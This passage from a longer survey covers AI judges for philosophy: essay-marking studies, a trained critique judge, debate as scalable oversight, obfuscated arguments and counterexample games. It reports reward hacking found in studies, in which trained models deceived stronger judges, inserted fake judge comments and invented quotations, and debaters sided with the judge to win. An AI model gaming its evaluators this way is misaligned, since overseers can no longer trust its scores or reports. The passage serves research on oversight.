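The order of two answers can also influence a judge that compares them. Two of the models that Ocampo's team tested mostly chose whichever argument came second. *J4R*, by Xu, Zhou and colleagues, describes a way to train judges to resist this bias. A developer can also show each pair in both orders and discard any verdict that changes, or have the judge score answers one at a time.

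A judge's preference for text that sounds like its own can distort a comparison between people and models. During training, a fixed bonus for machine-written prose would cancel out, because a model writes every answer. But if the bonus grows the more an answer sounds like a model, training will strengthen that style.

### Marking student essays

Student essays can be used to compare judge models with expert markers before any model is trained to score well with those judges. Nobody seems to have published a large study of philosophy essays, but Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best model's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. Each assignment had only one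 agreed human mark, so the researchers used older studies to see how closely human markers agree with each other. In one, correlations between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across psychology courses.

All three models gave marks that were too close to the middle. When human marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only about 2.5 to 3 on average. The weak correlation may explain most of this. If a marker's scores correlate at 0.5 with the human marks, its squared error is lowest when a 10-point difference in human marks becomes, on average, a 2.5-point difference in its own. The compression would be unfair to students, but it matters less for training, which depends mainly on whether the judge ranks answers to the same question correctly.

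All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent, so averaging their marks didn't reliably improve on the best model. The averaged marks also correlated reliably with 20 of 33 features of the writing, such as vocabulary and sentence complexity, while human marks correlated with only five. Averaging makes such correlations easier to detect by removing noise, and the models' marks weren't more closely tied to these features at Nottingham. Even so, training a model on these marks would strongly reward better vocabulary.

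Giving the models the university's full rubric didn't make any of them more accurate, and it made Gemini 3 Flash clearly worse. This may not conflict with the medical results as much as it seems to, because Gunjal and colleagues also found that generic criteria worked poorly as rewards. University rubrics usually cover many different assignments, so they can't specify which objection a particular essay should answer.

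Other studies disagree about how well models mark essays. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found fairly weak agreement between the marks given by people and those given by several GPT and Llama models. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in higher education* found that marks cluster toward the middle in the same way, even after extensive training of the models. By contrast, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that models scored Estonian school essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters.

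Law professors' judgments also seem easier to reproduce. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko and colleagues had 16 professors make 2,918 blind comparisons of short answers about contract law, and concluded that a judge model could reliably extend the evaluation to new models. But the professors largely shared standards for what counts as a good answer. A developer working on philosophy would first have to check whether their raters do too, since a judge model can't match a standard that the raters don't share.

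### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, describes an attempt to teach a model the standard behind LMCA. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. To get the rating, they averaged all ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gave 7 and 8 a 50% chance each, for example, the rating was 7.5.

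Rating in one pass takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It also suits LMCA, which has many scores but few written explanations that a model could learn to imitate. Before training, skipping the reasoning raised Qwen's ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108.

If the researchers had trained the model only on the average, it could have produced an average of 4.5 by giving 0 and 9 a 50% probability each, which would rule out every rating between terrible and superb. They therefore trained it toward a distribution, a bell curve (Gaussian) centred on the expert's rating. If the expert's rating corresponds to 6 and the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the target gives about 40% to 6, 24% each to 5 and 7, and 5% each to 4 and 8. The loss is −Σ q(d) log p(d), where q(d) is the target probability of digit d and p(d) is the model's. It penalizes near misses less than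 large ones, which makes sense when the experts themselves are unsure.

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways. After three passes through the training set, the judge had improved on the test critiques in all five splits. It closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one split, they also trained a judge for twelve passes.

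| Ranking error on test critiques | Before training | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Twelve passes roughly halved the error, which is impressive given that that judge had only 262 critiques to learn from. But the result comes from a single split of the critiques.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. The next table covers critiques in one test set that the expert scored 0.1 or below on LMCA's scale from 0 to 1.

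| Author of the critique | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before | Rated 0.9 or higher after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge scored both groups far too high. It overrated the machine-written critiques more, possibly because it favors fluent, confident prose, though some of the difference may come from how those critiques were selected for LMCA.

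The trained judge might just have learned to mark down anything that sounded machine-written, so the researchers tested it on paraphrased critiques. It rated them almost the same as the originals and kept its advantage over the untrained model. Results on Mandarin translations were less consistent. After three training passes, the trained judge did worse than the untrained model in two of the five divisions, although longer training may fix this.

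These tests make it unlikely that the judge relies on particular wording, but a paraphrase or translation usually keeps a critique's length, level of detail and type of objection. Since the long critiques written by LMCA's researchers were almost always strong, a judge could do well partly by rewarding detailed critiques. One could test this by padding weak critiques with accurate but irrelevant detail, and by cutting strong ones down to their central point.

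The researchers had not yet trained a model to write critiques that this judge would rate highly. They called this a natural next step and expected the trained model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Dhoot and colleagues have since used LMCA to test models as raters.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges very similar to the conceptual judge, which gave scores from 0 to 9 in one pass, and used their average scores as rewards for training writer models. The writers' scores from these judges kept rising while their scores from a stronger judge fell. Judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with the stronger judge only slightly more on a fixed test, but writers trained on them also got high scores from the stronger judge, by learning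 to deceive it. The conceptual judge's low error on test critiques is therefore weak evidence that it would work as a reward.

Updating the judge with fresh expert feedback might help. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment, with a stronger model standing in for the human expert. They repeatedly updated a weaker judge using the expert's written assessments of each model's latest work. For the experiment plans, this matched the gains from training on the expert's own scores, using a tenth as many expert assessments. A judge that learned only from the expert's scores was much easier to exploit, which is a concern for LMCA because most of its ratings have no explanation.

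Training directly on the expert took around 100,000 assessments, and a tenth of that is about 10,000. At ten minutes each, these would take a philosopher about ten months of full-time work, which is a lot but not absurd.

### Scoring a reconstructed argument

A low score from a judge model can also reflect the format of the test questions. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, July 2026) tested twelve models on arguments from encyclopedia articles about three major moral theories. The models had to supply the conclusion from given premises in some questions, and the premises for a given conclusion in others. In one question of the first kind, the premises are that refusing a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered, and that refusing it isn't irrational. The expected conclusion is that pleasure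 isn't the only thing of intrinsic value.

A judge model compared each answer with a reference argument. The score, called F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the answer's claims that match the reference and R is the share of the reference's claims that appear in the answer. The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. A model can score this low or lower even when it finds the right conclusion. If it lists that conclusion beside three wrong ones, it gets 0.4, and if it splits a two-part conclusion into two correct claims, it can get 0.

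The researchers then changed the instructions for five models. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. With the same improved instructions, the five models' average score over both types of question rose from 0.51 to 0.58. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent weakness came from the format and framing of the questions. That seems right, but some of the gain may come from the hint, since an argument is easier to reconstruct when the number of premises is known.

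Even the higher scores are hard to interpret, because the models probably already knew these famous arguments. Removing the source text from the questions that asked for a conclusion did little harm to scores, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by between 0.13 and 0.27. The judge's agreement with a human rater was also only moderate, at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no people took the test for comparison. If a developer used this score as a reward, a model might first learn how many claims to list.

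### A ladder of AI graders

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder plan" that uses AI graders to go beyond human ability. Philosophers grade the philosophical skill of a first generation of AI systems, and developers use the grades to make those systems somewhat better than most philosophers. The improved systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. Every step relies on the evaluation-generation gap. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a bit surprising if the gap suddenly closed, but accepts that it might.

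The plan also works only if models grade better as they get better at writing. Training may not have this effect, since the research on self-verification found that teaching a model to produce answers didn't improve its ability to check them. Developers could train graders separately, as the researchers did with Qwen, but that required expert ratings, and no person can supply good enough ratings once the systems surpass the philosophers.

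Small errors could add up over several generations. Suppose each generation's scores correlate at 0.9 with those of its own graders, and the errors at each step are independent. The correlation with the philosophers' scores would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, after five generations and about 0.35 after ten. The plan is meant to produce some departure from the philosophers' scores, because later graders should detect things the philosophers missed. But the philosophers couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the graders had improved or drifted.

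A shared bias would be worse than random error. If the first models used as graders slightly overrate confident prose, the systems they train will write more confidently and may learn to treat that style as a mark of good philosophy. If so, they would reward it more strongly when grading the next generation.

Checking whether several systems agree, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, might not catch a bias they share. In the study of psychology assignments, the three models tended to make the same mistakes even though they came from different companies. They agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

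Developers could have every generation of graders mark a hidden set of essays with planted errors. This would reveal a grader that had become worse at noticing mistakes people can recognise, but not one that failed only on subtler work. To study those subtler failures, developers could first try the whole chain of grading in mathematics. Students would grade the first generation's proofs, each generation would grade the next, and the developers would keep a proof checker's verdicts secret until the end. If the later proofs were wrong but still earned high marks, the method would have failed even in a field with much clearer standards than philosophy.

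A grader also has to stay reliable when a model is trained on its scores. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a single model trained on a judge model's rewards learned to exploit the judge in every set-up the researchers tried. They suspect that a model trained hard enough will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. They added an opponent with an incentive to point out the flaws to the judge.

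## Debate between AI systems before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two copies of a model receive the same question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser by the same amount. Both copies may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, the model can answer questions without holding a debate.

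### How a debate narrows a dispute

Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a truthful debater will usually beat a dishonest one, and a model that learns to win will become truthful, even about questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

For example, suppose one debater says there are 78,500 prime numbers below 1,000,000, when there are actually 78,498. The judge can't count them all, so the debater has to say how many lie below 500,000. If it gives the correct figure, 41,538, it must claim 36,962 for the upper half, which is two too many. Its opponent points to that half, and the debater has to split it again. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

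The judge follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. This can be enough because each debater picks the path that is worst for the other, and refuting one of an opponent's arguments wins the game. In a debate of two statements, the first debater wins if there is some statement x such that the judge still accepts the answer after every possible reply y. Similarly, a philosophical argument has to withstand every possible objection.

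A judge limited to quick calculations can check one model's solutions to problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues proved that the same judge could in theory get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between two perfect debaters. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, and it includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

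Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, and it identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images.

### Experiments with known answers

Later experiments used language. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a design in which debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argue for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who hasn't read it. The debaters can show the judge verified quotations. Researchers often compare this design with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong.

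Khan and colleagues used a design like this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48% unaided to 76%, and human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. Some of that gain probably came from the quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Philosophy is closer to this situation, because philosophers on opposite sides usually know the same facts.

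Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the mixed results. In their experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem and a second, the critic, decided whether to agree or object. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up that added mathematics, again found that debate helped only sufficiently capable judges. A developer can check these conditions in programming by running test suites, but can't find out in the same way whether a critic is right about free will more often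 than the judge.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges what they believed before and after a debate. The judges had to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development.

| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
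| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people more than consultancy did, but the individual judges only went from worse than guessing to slightly better than guessing. GPT-5.2's improvement was barely statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant.

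Most of these experiments tested models that hadn't trained on debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to find that training models to debate made judges more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested whether debate training also made a model better at solving problems. One model learned to write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise them, while a weaker model judged. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

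The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain from the critic was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it fell without the critic. That stability would be valuable in philosophy, where a developer can't measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

The model trained without a critic learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. The critic learned to complain about ambiguities in the wording of the problems, and it rarely acknowledged that a solution was correct, even when instructed to. Before the researchers imposed a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length. Against a weaker judge, it invented quotations. A judge in mathematics can often dismiss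 complaints about wording, but in philosophy such complaints are sometimes the best objection available, so a judge would find it harder to tell when the critic was only quibbling.

All these studies used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell whether judges were becoming more accurate or only more convinced. The researchers who ran the mathematics experiment consider the most critical open question to be whether the benefits carry over to fields without such answers.

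### What a philosophical debate narrows to

A debate about Newcomb's problem might go like this.

| Side | Statement | Can the judge check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both pays $1,000 more. | Yes, from the payoffs |
| One box | If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers can expect $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. | Yes, by arithmetic |
| Two boxes | Taking one box doesn't put the million there. | Yes, from the description of the case |
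| One box | It is still rational to choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. | No |
| Two boxes | It is rational to choose the act with the best effects. | No |

The debate narrows the dispute to a principle of rational choice, since by the end the two sides agree about the money and the causes. But this remaining disagreement is the hardest part to check, whereas in the prime-number debate it was the easiest.

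The debaters could next test the principles on other cases. Suppose a gene causes both a love of coffee and heart disease, and coffee itself is harmless. Drinking coffee is then evidence of having the disease, so the one-boxer's principle seems to advise against it, which sounds absurd. The one-boxer can reply that people who notice their craving already have that evidence, so drinking the coffee adds nothing. The two-boxer can then change the case so that people don't notice their cravings. At each stage the judge has to decide how absurd a principle's advice is, and even philosophers' judgments about cases shift with the order in which they read them.

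Suppose the judges are philosophers who favour taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem by 56% to 44%, as did those who took a side in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and that no debate changes their minds. A model that can choose its side will learn to always defend two boxes, because that wins more often. Even after thousands of debates, the developer will have learned only which answer most philosophers favour, which the survey had already shown.

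An experiment in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) suggests that something like this could happen. The researchers held debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. Without an answer key, they couldn't measure whether debate made the judge more accurate. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the same answer to a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. The researchers suspect that it mostly kept its prior opinion, though some of the dilemmas may have had a side with better arguments. When the debaters could choose their side and read a description of a judge likely to disagree with them, they often switched to the judge's side.

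The debaters were more persuasive when they defended positions they had favoured beforehand, which the researchers take as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This would be less reassuring in philosophy, where people can sincerely defend a false position. One-boxers and two-boxers on Newcomb's problem, for example, can both be sincere, but they can't both be right. Although the debaters were less persuasive when they argued against their own views, another model that compared individual arguments rated those arguments as clearer and more relevant.

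Irving and colleagues anticipated some of these difficulties. They asked whether people would be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments", and proposed rewarding a debater who successfully argues that a question can't be settled in the time available. That could be the most honest outcome for Newcomb's problem. But they warned that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. This is a serious risk in philosophy, where a skilled sceptic can cast doubt on almost any claim.

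They were also unsure how well debate handles conclusions that depend on many considerations. Someone assessing utilitarianism may have to weigh its simplicity against its verdicts on trolley cases, but a debate follows only one line of argument. One debater could state how much each consideration counts and let the other challenge any part of that summary. This works well if the considerations can simply be added together, but philosophers often disagree about how to combine them.

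### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win with an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime because it has no factor in any of a thousand ranges. The opponent may know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one range must contain a factor, but it may be unable to find out which. If the rules require it to pick out the false step, it can only guess. Questioning the dishonest debater won't help, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. In this example the judge could run the quick test, but many false claims have no such shortcut.

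The sorites paradox is a philosophical argument of this kind. Its premises are that ten thousand grains of sand make a heap and that removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap. It follows that after 9,999 grains are removed one at a time, the single grain left is still a heap. Almost everyone rejects this conclusion, but philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about which step fails, and some doubt that any single step does.

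The original theory of debate assumed that an honest debater could carry out exponentially many steps of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest debater needs only a feasible number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the honest debater still needs some feasible way to establish its answer, and perhaps nobody has one for philosophical questions.

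In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover–estimator debate as a response to obfuscated arguments. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) explains and tests the method. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it rates as least accurate, and the process repeats with that claim. The estimator can therefore express doubt about an argument without having to locate the error.

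The theoretical guarantee requires that small changes in these probabilities don't drastically change the conclusion, and the sorites shows how an argument can break this condition. If each of the 9,999 steps has an independent 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is less than 0.01%, and nobody can judge the steps finely enough to tell 99.9% from 99.99%.

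Guan and Hou trained a small Llama model in both roles on reading questions and found that it didn't learn to reason truthfully. They argue that the cause is a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training teaches, not just the model's size. But their model had only a billion parameters and sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about more capable models.

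### DebateGPT

In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tried to score debates without a judge deciding who won. Their algorithm, ArgRank, treats a debate as a network of statements that support one another. A statement scores well if other high-scoring statements support it, much as a search engine may rank a page highly because other highly ranked pages link to it. They trained a language model, DebateGPT, to do well on this score by debating itself.

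ArgRank draws on coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs, so a judge doesn't have to choose between one-boxing and two-boxing. But the statements on each side of that dispute already support one another well, and so do the claims in an elaborate conspiracy theory. A model could also raise its score by making the same point in several ways, since each version would support the others. Bricman and colleagues report that they found fundamental issues and room for improvement in their own tests of the method.

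Their idea of "bounded defensibility" may be more useful. It describes how much attack a set of arguments can withstand, given limits on the opponents' time, number of attempts and skill. Winning a debate is evidence of this strength, which is different from truth. Logical positivism, for example, withstood many able critics before it failed against later ones. Reporting the limits along with the result would make it harder to mistake a win over a weak opponent for proof.

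### Objections without a winner

A developer can use debate to find objections and ignore who wins. The finding that one critique gives most of the benefit suggests a short procedure in which one model writes an argument, another writes an objection, and raters score the objection. A debate would also give raters some of the context that Cooper and colleagues consider important. For example, a reply might show that the original argument had already answered the objection, which a rater reading quickly could miss.

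A critic should also identify the right flaw. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note that most research on debate and similar methods checks only whether judges reach the correct verdict, not whether they reject a bad solution for the right reason. Their five datasets contain correct and flawed solutions in fields including medicine, mathematics and programming, with experts' notes on the errors. They test whether a model can tell that a solution is flawed, and separately whether it finds the same error as the expert. One set of test items consists of arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify its flaw.

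The bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument had this kind of mistake. Its verdict, that the argument fails to bridge the is–ought gap, was correct, but it placed the error in the wrong premise. A judge who checked only the verdict would have rewarded it. None of the datasets covers philosophy, but researchers could build a similar one from flawed arguments where experts on both sides of a dispute agree on the location of the error.

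Debate could also help separate the parts of a dispute that judges can settle from those they can't. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, to see whether it still swings back and forth at the end. A developer could do this with judges who start out on opposite sides, and use the verdict as a reward only if they converge. One-boxers and two-boxers would probably converge on whether a calculation is correct, but not on which principle of rational choice to accept. Judges who converge can still share a mistake. The make-up of the panel also matters. Carro and colleagues (2026) found that when panels of similar judges deliberated, judges in the minority who started out right changed their answers more often than those who started out wrong. On diverse panels, this pattern reversed.

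Where the judges don't converge, the model could try to state what still divides them. The developer would have to prevent it from just saying that both sides have a point, perhaps by requiring a specific claim that one side accepts and the other rejects. Researchers could then ask new readers whether they accept that claim and, separately, which boxes they would take. If readers' answers about the claim strongly predicted which boxes they chose, researchers would have found a real source of the disagreement without having to decide who was right.

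## Counterexamples and formal validity as the checkable parts of philosophy

Some steps in philosophy have answers that nearly everyone can check, even though debates about Newcomb's problem end in a dispute over principles. One clear counterexample can refute a definition, and a computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. A developer could reward a model for finding counterexamples or giving valid arguments without first deciding who is right about knowledge or rational choice.

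### Gettier's counterexample

Conceptual analysis is the attempt to define a concept by listing conditions that every instance meets and nothing else does. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) attacked the analysis on which a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and their belief is justified.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither of these things. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he seems to be right only by luck.

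Gettier's argument here depends on two claims, that the analysis counts Smith's belief as knowledge and that the belief isn't knowledge. We check the first by applying the definition to the case, and the second by judging whether the concept of knowledge applies. These checks can give different results. For example, if a bachelor is defined as an unmarried man, then the Pope is a bachelor, but many people would hesitate to call him one.

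The definition check is mostly mechanical, though even Gettier's case requires some argument. Gettier states two assumptions needed to call Smith's belief justified: a person can be justified in believing something false, and justification carries over to whatever the person deduces from a justified belief. Someone who rejects the second assumption can deny that Smith's belief was justified and still hold that knowledge is justified true belief.

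A developer could automate much of the definition check by replacing the concept's name with an invented word. A judge model that reads "a blick is an unmarried man" has to apply the definition, because "blick" has no other meaning to rely on. This would make a good filter, since persuasive writing is unlikely to convince the judge that a married man is unmarried. It would be useless as the whole reward, because an ordinary bachelor also fits the definition and isn't a counterexample.

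The concept check needs people's answers, or a model that predicts them. For everyday words, these answers may be more than a proxy for the truth, because whether a bread bowl is a sandwich depends on little besides how people use the word. Most people could more plausibly be mistaken about what counts as "knowledge" or "wrong".

### The Counterexample Game

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models criticize and revise definitions. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short starting definition for each of 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. One model described a case that the definition would misclassify, another revised the definition to handle it, and the process repeated. They instructed the revising model not to make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

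In 120 of these chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In another 120, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts for ten rounds. Opus also judged counterexamples from all the chains. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples from early rounds of Opus's chains, without knowing which round each came from.

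| Definition | Proposed counterexample | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A game is an activity done for fun | A stressed professional plays poker without enjoying it | All five people and Opus accepted it |
| A neighbour must be in close proximity | A rural family's nearest "neighbour" is two miles away | The people and Opus rejected it |
| A later definition of "game" | Children play make-believe with no fixed rules | Four people rejected it, Opus accepted it |
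| To accuse is to say someone did something wrong | A mother tells a child, "You left the milk out again" | Three people accepted it, two did not |

In the poker case, the player isn't having fun, so the definition excludes the activity. But poker is obviously a game, so the definition is too narrow. A stubborn defender could reply that people generally play poker for fun, even if this player doesn't, but all six judges evidently applied the definition to this particular player.

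The neighbour case fails the definition check, because two miles can be close in the countryside. The make-believe case depends on what counts as a game. Four people said that make-believe without rules isn't a game, while Opus said it was, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. Ordinary usage is evidence of what a word means, but game theorists are a poor authority on that, since they also call price wars games. If the four people are right, revising the definition to include make-believe would make it worse, and a model trained on Opus's verdicts would learn to make such revisions.

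The milk case shows that a definition can be too vague to check. One rater pointed out that "to say someone did something wrong" could mean saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong, or saying both that they did it and that it was wrong.

### How far the model judge agreed with people

On average, the people accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. Opus and an individual person gave the same verdict 64% of the time, but two judges will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

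κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the fraction of items on which two judges agree, and c is the fraction on which they would agree by chance, given the share of items each accepts. If one judge accepts 32% of items at random and the other accepts 60% at random, they both accept 19% and both reject 27%, so c is 0.46. If a is 0.64, κ is about 0.33.

| Judges compared | Same verdict | κ |
|---|---|---|
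| Two people (ten pairs) | 57–78% | 0.10–0.38 |
| Opus and one person (five pairs) | 57–72% | 0.23–0.46 |
| Opus and the majority of the people | 68% | 0.42 |

By this measure, Opus agreed with people at least as much as they agreed with one another. This is partly because people didn't agree much, which limits how high any judge could score.

If the people were right, most of Opus's errors were in accepting bad counterexamples. The five people gave 300 verdicts in total, and 108 of these differed from Opus's. In 96 of the 108, Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. The people agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. Opus would therefore be useful for filtering out bad counterexamples, but a model trained to produce counterexamples that Opus accepts would often be rewarded for ones that people reject.

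### Longer definitions, but not better ones

The share of counterexamples that Opus rated valid fell steeply along the chains. When the three models took turns, it fell from 48% at the start to 9% by the fiftieth round. In Opus's own chains, it fell from 69% at the start to between 17% and 30% in the last five rounds. The true figures are probably lower, since people accepted only about half as many counterexamples as Opus did in the sample they both rated.

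This fall probably happened because the models ran out of good objections and carried on objecting. They had to produce a counterexample in every round, and the next model revised the definition whether or not the counterexample was any good. Better definitions could also explain the fall, since a perfect definition has no valid counterexamples, but Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose only a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off. The average definition also grew from 11 words to 95, and its rating for conciseness dropped from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. Opus supplied all these ratings, however, and may have missed subtle improvements.

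Letting the models see the earlier rounds made almost no difference. In Opus's chains, the requirement that an expert must understand principles, rather than just know a lot, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain. Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play, and philosophers' best definitions have often taken decades, so it's unclear how much better a person would do in ten rounds.

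The results suggest training the two roles differently. The critic should be rewarded for saying when it has no good objection, and a case should have to pass both checks before anyone revises the definition. A developer could score definitions by how many cases they classify correctly, with a penalty for length. The cases need to have verdicts that people agree on, and they need to be hidden from the model so that it can't write a definition that just lists them.

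### Whether people share the verdict on Gettier cases

An early study suggested that many people didn't share philosophers' verdict on Gettier cases. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) asked students at Rutgers University about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that her Buick was stolen and that she replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Almost 30% of Western students said that Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car, compared with more than 50% of East Asian students and more than 60% of students with roots in the Indian subcontinent. The researchers challenged philosophers who appeal to "our" intuitions to say whom they mean by "we."

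Larger studies have mostly failed to find such a cultural divide. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States all denied knowledge in some cases of justified true belief. *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues) extended the work to 24 sites and 17 languages. In its story, Paul's wife hasn't come home, and a hospital tells him it has a patient with her name. The patient is a stranger, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital. The researchers asked participants in two ways whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital.

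When people could answer that Paul "thought he knew" but did not know, roughly 70% to 90% chose this at 23 of the sites. The exception was a sample of about 20 Bedouins in Israel. When people were asked simply whether Paul knew, their answers were much more mixed, and at five sites, including those in France and Italy, most said that he did. The results may differ because "know" can mean "feel certain". The longer wording may also have made people more likely to say that Paul did not know, as critics said of an earlier study with a similar question.

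People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to side with philosophers, which is some reason to trust the philosophers' verdict. But conscientious people were less likely to agree with them, and nobody has a good explanation for that.

*Registered Replication Report* (Hall, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from more than 4,700 people in 19 countries and regions. Participants read stories about someone identifying an object. Each of the three stories had a version in which the person was straightforwardly right, one in which the person was right by luck because convincing fakes or lookalikes surrounded the real object, and one in which the person was wrong. The table shows how many participants said the person knew what the object was.

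| Story | No complication | Lucky | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel sees a rare squirrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald sees a barn | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma picks out a diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three | 57% | 43% | 18% |

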